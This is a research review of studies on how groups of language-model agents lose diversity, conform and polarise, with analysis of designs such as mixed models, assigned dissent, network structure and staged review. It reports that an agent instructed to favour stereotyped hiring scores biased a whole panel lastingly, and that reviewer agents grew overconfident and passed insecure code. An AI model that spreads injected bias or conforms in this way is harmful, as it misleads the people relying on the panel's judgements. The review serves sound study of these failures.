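Communities with the standard AI lost variety quickly and settled on poorer solutions. Personalising the AI prevented this only when researchers did not consult it too often. Late in the simulation, the personalised AI could offer little further improvement, but consulting it still used up a turn. In communities where half the researchers had access, those without it kept exploring, and their discoveries could spread.

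Giving only half the community access to the AI also reduces the total number of queries, which may account for some of the advantage. O'Brien and colleagues could separate the two effects by testing a community in which everyone has the AI but asks it half as often. Frequent use of personalised AI also helped when the researchers made each choice depend on ten others instead of five.

Unlike most personalised products, the simulated AI has information about which combination works best. A chatbot usually has to infer what its user likes, and it may preserve differences between people simply by agreeing with each of them.

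### Whether AI collectives could add to human variety

Lai, Potter and colleagues (2024) propose in *Evolving AI Collectives Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation* that models could supply fresh variation themselves. They let ten agents running on Claude 2.1 choose their own conversation partners for 30 rounds. Agents that talked frequently developed topics further from the group's average. The researchers then asked for sentences containing seven unrelated words and measured the variance of the embeddings.

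| Who wrote the sentences | Variance | Valid sentences |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, asked repeatedly | 0.078 | 82% |
| Pairs that the agents chose themselves | 0.091 | 95% |
| Pairs of agents far apart in the network | 0.110 | 93% |

The gain for freely chosen pairs was not statistically significant (p = 0.254). The gain for distant pairs was significant, but people had arranged those pairs, so it is not evidence for leaving agents to themselves. The study also did not include a comparison with pairs of agents that had never talked before, so working in pairs could explain some of the difference.

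The experiment had no human participants, so it did not test whether such groups increase human diversity. Data from Moltbook cast some doubt on whether free interaction takes agents beyond the human range. Chakraborty and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.321 between comments in Moltbook threads, compared with 0.225 in Reddit threads on the same broad subjects. People might still benefit from less varied AI text if it contained ideas they would not otherwise have met.

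### The missing long-run data

Writers in the experiments by Dong and Yakura and by Jo and Raghavan typically spent 12 to 25 minutes on the study, and the student discussions lasted four days. None of these studies shows whether people's ideas stay more alike after they stop using AI, or whether people learn over the years to avoid its most common suggestions. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) also notes that most experiments leave the person in charge of the task, so they reveal little about writing that AI produces mostly by itself.

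A longer study could give some people access to AI for a year and measure the variety of their unaided work before, during and after that period. Randomising whole schools or forums would be better than randomising individuals. People without access still read what AI users write, so comparing people in the same community could miss changes that affect everyone. Researchers would also need regular samples of new public writing, with reliable records of how much of it came from models, to tell whether the supply of fresh variation is shrinking.

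## Group designs meant to preserve disagreement and participation

A closed group of agents has no people in it to add fresh ideas, so its variety depends on how designers set it up. They can choose which models take part, whose output each agent reads and when, and what enters from outside, and each choice targets a different problem.

| Design choice | What designers hope it will prevent |
|---|---|
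| Mixing models | Agents starting with the same ideas and blind spots |
| Separate work before discussion | The first speaker setting everyone's direction |
| Assigned dissent | Silence from agents that see a problem |
| Fewer links between agents | One opinion reaching everyone at once |
| More weight on an agent's own view | Agents dropping good answers under pressure |
| Larger groups | Too few ideas to choose from |
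| Changes to memory | Agents repeating or forgetting earlier points |
| Outside input | The group feeding only on its own text |

### Thirteen attempts to widen an open conversation

Kong and colleagues tested mixed-model groups, outside disturbance, and changes to group size, memory, sampling, prompts and training. In their standard set-up, three copies of one model talked in random order with no topic, roles or goal. A separate model decided which agents received each message. Every prompt included recent messages and older ones retrieved from the agent's memory. They ran each of five models three times for 1,000 rounds, and tested most interventions in three 200-round runs per model.

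The researchers cut each run into blocks of ten rounds and calculated one embedding per block. They measured each block's distance from the first block of its own run, and the distance between separate runs at the same point. A successful intervention would raise one of these distances while the text stayed coherent.

In the long runs, the average cosine distance between the first ten rounds and the last 500 was only 0.192. Reddit threads on the same topics moved further from their starting points, and their Vendi score, as a share of its maximum, was 31 percentage points higher than the agents'.

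| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Temperature raised from 0 to 2 | Vocabulary grew 21-fold in GPT-4-mini and 36-fold in Phi-4, but distances in meaning shrank |
| Longer messages | No reliable gain |
| Sampling that avoids earlier text | More vocabulary, but runs became more alike |
| No long-term memory | More vocabulary, but both distances in meaning fell |
| More varied selection of memories | No reliable gain |
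| Six other prompts, including personas | No consistent gain across models |
| Three different models in one group | No reliable gain |
| Models with fewer safety refusals | No reliable gain |
| Steering against sycophancy | Bias towards compliance fell by 58 per cent, but diversity did not rise |
| Training that rewarded diversity | Runs moved apart, but the text became repetitive and often nonsensical |
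| One, five or ten agents | More vocabulary in larger groups, but no consistent gain in meaning |
| Two other software frameworks | No reliable gain |
| Random disturbance every 30 rounds | Meaning fluctuated without a lasting gain |

Only the training that rewarded diversity led to a statistically significant gain, and it did so by producing nonsense. The temperature result probably also reflects nonsense. The text in the Phi-4 runs had lost its meaning rather than converged on an idea. Long stretches of random words can have similar embeddings, which would explain why the distance between those runs fell from 0.45 to 0.02.

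A lone model slowed down in much the same way as the groups, so changing how agents treat each other can at best reduce any further narrowing that contact between them causes.

The failure of 13 interventions is not conclusive, because with three runs per model a moderate benefit could easily miss statistical significance. The distance from the starting point can also level off without any narrowing. If a group picked a new topic at random in every block, each later block would be about equally far from the first. The fall in the Vendi score is more direct evidence of narrowing, but it was small (0.020 on a scale that ends at 1, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.003 to 0.038).

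The agents also had no task and nothing to disagree about, so the study provides little evidence about a panel with a decision to make. After 1,000 rounds, the models' texts still differed enough that a classifier could usually tell which of five models had written one. It gave the true model an average probability of 72 to 99 per cent, compared with 20 per cent by chance. A mixed group therefore had some differences to draw on, although mixing three models produced no reliable gain in this study.

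### Panels that score and revise

Ganesh and colleagues gave their agents jobs. Each group worked for five rounds. The researchers repeated every test ten times with different random seeds.

- In coding, one agent wrote programs for 280 security-related tasks. Four reviewers, responsible for security, efficiency, correctness and readability, scored each program from 1 to 5.
- In hiring, four evaluators scored CVs from 1 to 5. The researchers used 200 pairs of a job and a CV, with 40 versions of each CV that implied different genders and ethnicities.
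- In peer review, three reviewers scored 1,950 papers from 1 to 10. Another agent summarised the discussion, and one replied as the papers' author.

They looked for three changes from round to round: lower variance in the scores (conformity), a mean closer to the nearest end of the scale (polarisation) and a smaller change in the mean than before (inertia).

If a group's mean score on a five-point scale rises from 3.4 to 3.8 and then to 3.9, it moves towards the top of the scale, which is polarisation. The second increase is 0.1, compared with 0.4 for the first, and this slowing is inertia. Whether the group has conformed depends on the individual scores.

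All three trends appeared in all three tasks. In most settings, the variance fell to about half its initial value or less. The mean moved up to half a point towards an extreme, and its last change was less than about a fifth of its first. The harm came from the positions the groups settled on.

In coding, review reduced the overall rate of security flaws by up to half. But some flaws, including unsafe web redirects, became more common among programs with an average score of at least 3, which the researchers treated as ready for use. Several models had the same weaknesses. The increase came partly from new flaws in the code and partly from reviewers becoming too confident. In peer review, the gap between the average scores of different research areas widened from round to round, and the same areas did worse whichever model the group used.

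For two rounds of the hiring task, one evaluator had instructions to favour stereotyped outcomes. The other evaluators' scores stayed biased afterwards, which Ganesh and colleagues attribute to conformity, polarisation and inertia. The shared record may be part of the mechanism, because each evaluator's next prompt repeats scores and reasons that the biased agent has influenced. If so, replacing the biased agent would not be enough, and the panel would have to start again from the CV with fresh copies of the agents and none of the earlier discussion. The researchers did not report testing this.

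Rerunning the groups with different random seeds changed individual scores and the wording of the code, but the same kinds of flaw, spread of bias and gaps between research areas appeared each time. Rerunning a panel that has a blind spot therefore does not replace getting an independent opinion.

Mixed-model groups had the same failures. In coding, the researchers tried all six ways of giving the programmer one of three models and the reviewers another. In peer review, they tried all six ways of dividing three models between the reviewers, the summariser and the author. Reviewers on the same panel therefore presumably shared a model in both tasks, whereas in hiring every evaluator ran on a different one. The coding result is good evidence that reviewers from one model family miss flaws in code written by another, but weaker evidence about panels whose reviewers all run on different models.

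### Mixed models that produced more varied ideas

Mixing models worked better in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026). Groups of agents, usually three, discussed a machine-learning topic and then wrote one research proposal. The researchers normally ran 50 separate sessions on each of 20 topics. They calculated a Vendi score from the proposals on each topic, so the score measures variety between sessions, not disagreement within one. In a check with five doctoral students, the set of proposals judged more diverse also had the higher Vendi score in 87 per cent of comparisons.

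In the standard groups, all agents ran on DeepSeek-V3. The mixed groups combined DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

| Personas | One model | Three models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts from different fields | 2.20 | 2.94 | +34% |
| A leader and two collaborators | 2.29 | 2.62 | +15% |
| First-year doctoral students | 2.76 | 2.64 | −4% |

Only the gain for the experts was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues conclude that mixing models reduces the deference that authority creates, and that groups of students have little deference to begin with. Transcripts support the first part of this account. In sessions with a leader, collaborators opened with phrases such as "Building on" about 61 per cent of the time and with disagreement fewer than 1 per cent of the time.

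A larger test contradicts the second part. When the mixed groups of students worked on all 20 topics, they scored 3.40, 24 per cent more than the single-model groups, and scored higher on 19 of the topics. The smaller test compared results from only five topics with a single-model average over all 20. It also had 25 sessions per topic instead of the usual 50, and Vendi scores tend to rise with the number of texts. The larger test is more reliable, so mixing probably helps groups without a leader too.

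It is less certain that the mixture itself caused the gain, because the single-model comparison used only DeepSeek-V3. If all-Claude groups also scored 3.40, designers could get the same benefit by switching models. Chen and colleagues would need results from all-GPT-4o and all-Claude groups to rule this out.

The discussion format may matter more than the models. The differences in the larger test imply that DeepSeek-V3 groups without assigned roles scored about 1.66. Groups of the same kind scored 3.13 in another experiment, where every agent saw the whole history and spoke in turn. That gap is more than twice the gain of 0.65 from mixing models, though the calculations may have differed in some other way.

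### Why the results on mixed models differ

| | Kong | Ganesh | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | None | Scoring and revising | Writing proposals |
| Length | 200 rounds | 5 rounds | A few rounds |
| Measure | Distance in meaning | Flaws, bias and gaps in scores | Variety of final proposals |
| Effect of mixing | No reliable gain | Same failures | Higher diversity |

The task probably explains much of the disagreement. One agent with an unusual idea can change a proposal because the others only have to adopt it, but a reviewer who notices an unusual flaw has to outweigh colleagues who missed it. Suppose the security reviewer gives a program 1 out of 5 and the other three give it 5. The average is 4, well above the cut-off of 3 that Ganesh and colleagues used. A panel that averages its scores can therefore lose the kind of difference that mixing models is supposed to add. If any one reviewer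 could block a program, the same mixture might catch more flaws but also raise more false alarms.

Shared blind spots limit the benefit in both tasks but do more harm in reviewing. Two models can propose different projects and still overlook the same unsafe redirect, especially if both are highly accurate, because such models tend to share more of their errors.

The length of a run could matter too, because mixed groups may begin with more variety and lose it over hundreds of rounds. The agents from five cultures became more alike after seeing each other's answers just once. Nobody has run the proposal-writing groups for 200 rounds to see whether their advantage lasts.

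The measures also capture different things. Proposals can vary between sessions even if the agents within each session agree completely. A panel's scores can stay widely spread while every member misses the same flaw. To settle the disagreement, researchers would have to give the same mixed and single-model groups both kinds of task, and record each agent's judgement as well as the final result.

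### Separate work before discussion

In the nominal group technique, which Delbecq and colleagues developed for human groups, members write down their ideas alone before they talk. This should stop the first speaker from setting the direction, and it lets members think without waiting for others to finish. Chen and colleagues found that agent groups whose members first wrote separately began with more varied ideas than ordinary groups.

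The advantage did not last until the final proposals. In a comparison using only DeepSeek-V3, separate writing produced less variety between sessions on all 20 topics when the agents were given senior-researcher personas.

| Personas | Discussion from the start | Separate writing first |
|---|---|---|
| Senior researchers | 3.13 | 2.67 |
| First-year doctoral students | 2.24 | 2.20 |

One possible reason is that a copy of a model working alone tends to write its most likely idea. If this happens in all 50 sessions, every group starts from much the same material. In a group that talks from the start, a chance remark can redirect the discussion, so different sessions go in different directions. Separate writing would then stop agents from influencing each other without removing the habits they share. The two formats also differed in schedule, including when the leader joined in, so isolation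 may not explain the whole difference.

Separate writing may still work within a group despite this result. Three agents might have produced three good ideas, then dropped two to agree on one proposal. The Vendi score of the final proposals would not reflect the dropped ideas. Researchers could check for this by counting the distinct ideas before discussion and tracking what happens to each one.

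Chen and colleagues also tried isolating small subgroups instead of individuals. Software divided the agents at random in every round, and they saw only messages from their own subgroup. A leader then read the last few rounds and wrote the result. Variety rose partway through the discussion, and critical exchanges later on stayed more frequent than in ordinary groups. A language model identified those exchanges on a scale that combined disagreement with novelty, so some may have been new suggestions rather than objections.

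### Assigned dissent

An assigned dissenter is an agent instructed to argue against the view that the group is forming. The design is meant for groups in which several agents have noticed a problem but keep quiet, since one objection may make it easier for the others to speak. In the test of pluralistic ignorance, GPT-4o was the only model with which a single objection often had this effect, and the agents in that test already had objections in their prompts. The conformity studies did not test whether a permanent dissenter keeps a group open to disagreement when no other agent has seen the problem.

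The hiring experiment provides some indirect evidence, because its biased evaluator was in effect a dissenter with a bad cause. This one agent, which had fixed instructions, swayed the whole panel, and its influence continued after it was gone. A dissenter with a good cause might have the same effect, but a group that gives in to any persistent objector will also give up correct answers when the objector is wrong.

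Suppose a group is right 80 per cent of the time, and a dissenter overturns 30 per cent of its wrong answers and 10 per cent of its right ones. Accuracy falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78 per cent. To break even, the dissenter would have to overturn wrong answers at four times the rate of right ones, because the group gives four times as many right answers. Dissent is worth more when the group is often wrong, or when a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm.

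Instructing an agent to dissent also creates problems. A dissenter that runs on the same model as the others can't raise a flaw that the model doesn't recognise, and it may invent one to fulfil its role. If the other agents know about the role, they may dismiss its objections as routine. Several dissenters that never yield could act as a committed minority and tip the group towards the opposite view. Designers could limit these risks by rotating the role, restricting it to one round and requiring evidence that other agents can check.

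### Who reads whom, and how much weight each agent gives itself

Network shape and self-weighting determine how strongly others can influence an agent. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, varied both in groups of seven agents that judged 448 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes. Each agent called a claim true or false and stated its confidence. Software then combined the agent's answer with those of its neighbours:

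score = [αpy + (1 − α)Σpⱼyⱼ] / [αp + (1 − α)Σpⱼ]

Here y is 0 if the agent answers "true" and 1 if it answers "false", and p is its confidence. The sums run over the neighbours j. If the score is at least 0.5, the software records "false" as the agent's answer. The self-weight α ranges from 0 (only the neighbours count) to 1 (only the agent counts).

Because the formula adds up the neighbours' weights, an agent's influence on its own answer also depends on how many neighbours it has. If all agents are equally confident, an α of 0.75 gives an agent's own answer 60 per cent of the weight when it has two neighbours, so it relies mostly on itself, but only 33 per cent when it has six, so it mostly defers to them.

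The table gives the results for GPT-4o. Agents with two neighbours formed a ring, and with six neighbours everyone was connected to everyone else.

| α | Accuracy, 2 neighbours | Rounds to agree | Accuracy, 6 neighbours | Rounds to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 6.4 | 74% | 5.8 |
| 0.25 | 73% | 6.2 | 77% | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 5.7 | 82% | 3.8 |
| 0.75 | 79% | 5.1 | 85% | 3.4 |
| 1 | 78% | 5.0 | 80% | 2.9 |

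An α of 0.75 usually gave the highest accuracy for all three models tested. Han and colleagues interpret this as a balance between independence and influence. Their figures show the fastest agreement at α = 1, which contradicts their statement that a lower self-weight tends to speed up agreement.

The prompts help to explain this. At α = 1 the formula ignores the neighbours, but each agent still reads their answers and reasons before giving its own, so it can conform to them. The average times may also leave out groups that never agreed, since those groups have no agreement time. Either way, α = 1 does not test isolated agents. To make an agent independent, a designer has to remove the other agents' answers from its prompt.

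More links made groups faster and, on average, more accurate, but also increased the number of confident errors, especially when self-weights were low. If a system asks a person for help only when its agents disagree, it will never ask when they are unanimously wrong. A sparse network makes more mistakes overall, but more of them may show up as disagreement.

In star-shaped networks, six outer agents reported to a central agent that made the decision. A GPT-4o centre was right 82 per cent of the time when half the outer agents ran on GPT-3.5. A GPT-3.5 centre with GPT-4o agents on one side reached only 77 per cent, so strong advisers did not make up for a weaker decision-maker. The central agent also agreed more often with outer agents that shared its model. With GPT-4o at the centre, the rates were 87 per cent for those agents and 74 per cent for the others. Han and colleagues call this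 an alignment bias, but two copies of a model often give the same answer without any contact, so the higher agreement may come from their similarity rather than a bias.

In the study, fully connected groups that mixed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o took longer to agree than single-model groups, and their final accuracy depended mainly on which model had the majority. Slower agreement leaves more time for correction, but here it did not make up for weaker members. The study used older models and claims with known answers, so its best value of α is unlikely to apply to open questions.

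### Larger groups and the claim about 500 distinct agents

Adding agents should increase the chance that one of them has a different idea. When Chen and colleagues increased the group size from three to seven in the proposal-writing study, the average Vendi score rose from 3.09 to 3.32, with gains on 17 of 20 topics. They also divided the score by the number of agents and reported that this ratio fell from 1.03 to 0.47. The ratio exaggerates the problem, because the score measures variety among 50 proposals from separate groups, and there is no reason to expect it to double when the group size does. Still, a 7 per cent gain is small for more than twice as many agents.

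Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) describe PspMAS in *Scaling Multi-Agent Systems with Prospect-State Propagation*. The system simulates an economy in which each agent repeatedly decides whether to work and how much to spend. They argue that agents become alike when a language model keeps compressing their histories into summaries. PspMAS therefore also stores three numbers for each agent, which represent its reference point for gains and losses, its aversion to loss and its treatment of probabilities. Simple rules update these numbers at every step.

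The researchers calculate an effective number of agents and divide it by the actual number. The last column of the table converts their percentages for PspMAS back into effective numbers.

| Agents | Summaries only | PspMAS | Effective number in PspMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 68.2% | 73.8% | 15 |
| 50 | 40.3% | 67.5% | 34 |
| 200 | 21.2% | 59.6% | 119 |
| 500 | 20.1% | 56.5% | 283 |

PspMAS preserves more diversity than summaries do, but even by its own measure it does not keep 500 agents distinct. The measure also favours the method, because it counts some variety that the method itself adds. Half of the measure compares the agents' recent actions, and the other half compares the three stored numbers, one of which the update rules change by a random amount at every step.

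Suppose all 500 agents had completely different stored numbers but behaved in only 50 ways, with ten agents sharing each. The effective number would still be about 267, or 53 per cent, close to the reported result. The true number of distinct behaviours could be higher than 50, but Chen, Chen and Karray do not give a figure for actions alone. The agents also don't talk to each other, so the study can't show whether 500 agents would keep different opinions in a discussion.

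### Memory and outside input

Memory can preserve an agent's differences from the others, but it also preserves what the group has already agreed on. When Kong and colleagues removed long-term memory from GPT-4-mini agents, the conversations became less diverse in meaning, perhaps because the agents lost material they could have returned to. In the hiring panels, by contrast, the record of earlier rounds may have preserved the bias of an agent that had been removed. A designer might therefore let agents keep their own notes and sources but discard the group's earlier verdicts.

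Outside input is supposed to replace the variety that a closed group loses. Kong and colleagues added a disturbance every 30 rounds, but it did not do this for long, as one would expect if a group tends to return to its usual themes. If each disturbance lost a fifth of its remaining strength every round, only about 0.1 per cent would be left after 30 rounds. Random noise also gives agents nothing to reason about. New data, an experimental result or a question from a person could have a more lasting effect, because it can change which answers make sense. This remains untested in these long conversations, though the researchers call for regular new data and perspectives.

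### The trade-off between apathy and conformity

Most of these designs change how much agents respond to each other. Agents that respond more are less apathetic, but bad arguments can then spread as easily as good ones. Isolated agents keep their own views but can't benefit from each other's corrections. On Moltbook, a large group of agents gained little from exchanging messages that hardly affected anyone.

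This example shows the drawback of each extreme. Five reviewers check a program. Each has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a real flaw and, if the program is sound, a 10 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, independently of the others. In the designs with discussion, the group automatically accepts an objection that at least three reviewers raised on their own. Otherwise it accepts the objection with the stated probability.

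| Design | Real flaws reported | Sound programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes, majority decides | 16% | 1% |
| Everyone follows the first reviewer | 30% | 10% |
| Separate reviews, then discussion that accepts 60% of all objections | 56% | 25% |
| Separate reviews, then discussion that accepts 60% of valid and 10% of false objections | 56% | 5% |

When reviewers work in isolation, most of the flaws they find are lost, because three of them rarely notice the same one. If they all copy the first reviewer, the other four add nothing. Groups that review separately and then discuss find far more flaws, but they also reject a quarter of the sound programs if they accept valid and false objections equally often. This design does well at both catching flaws and accepting sound programs only when reviewers respond more to valid objections than to false ones.

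A staged design tries to get there by separating independence from responsiveness in time:

1. Each agent writes its answer and reasons without seeing the others', and software stores them.
2. Software lists the different objections without saying who raised them or how many agents agree.
3. Each agent must answer every objection, either by accepting it or by giving a reason to reject it.
4. The agents vote privately, and software compares the result with their first answers.

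The first step guards against conformity. The second leaves out names and numbers, which removes the main cue for following a majority, and the third guards against apathy. None of the studies above tested the whole sequence, and results for its parts are mixed. Writing separately increased variety at the start but not in the final proposals. In the conformity experiments, agents that had given a private answer still abandoned it when their peers were unanimous. However, those agents could see how many peers disagreed with them.

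Staging also keeps agents independent only until their first discussion. After that they have all read the same text, so having them think separately again does not make them independent. For a second independent stage, the designer would need fresh copies that had not seen the discussion.

No schedule can help if the reviewers are too alike. If all five notice the same flaws, they report 30 per cent of all flaws under every design in the table. They would also raise the same false alarms, which would be harder to reject because all five agreed. Staging can bring out differences between agents, but those differences have to come from mixed models or different sources of information.

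Whether a group can accept correct objections and resist mistaken ones depends largely on the task. In the conformity tests, prompts to reason or reconsider mostly made agents harder to persuade, whether their peers were right or wrong. An outside check is more promising. For example, a reviewer who claims that a program has a security flaw can attach a test for software to run, and the result doesn't depend on what the majority thinks. Disputed questions of value have no such test, but the group could report the minority's position and reasons along with its decision, so that agents don't have to give up a view just to finish the task.
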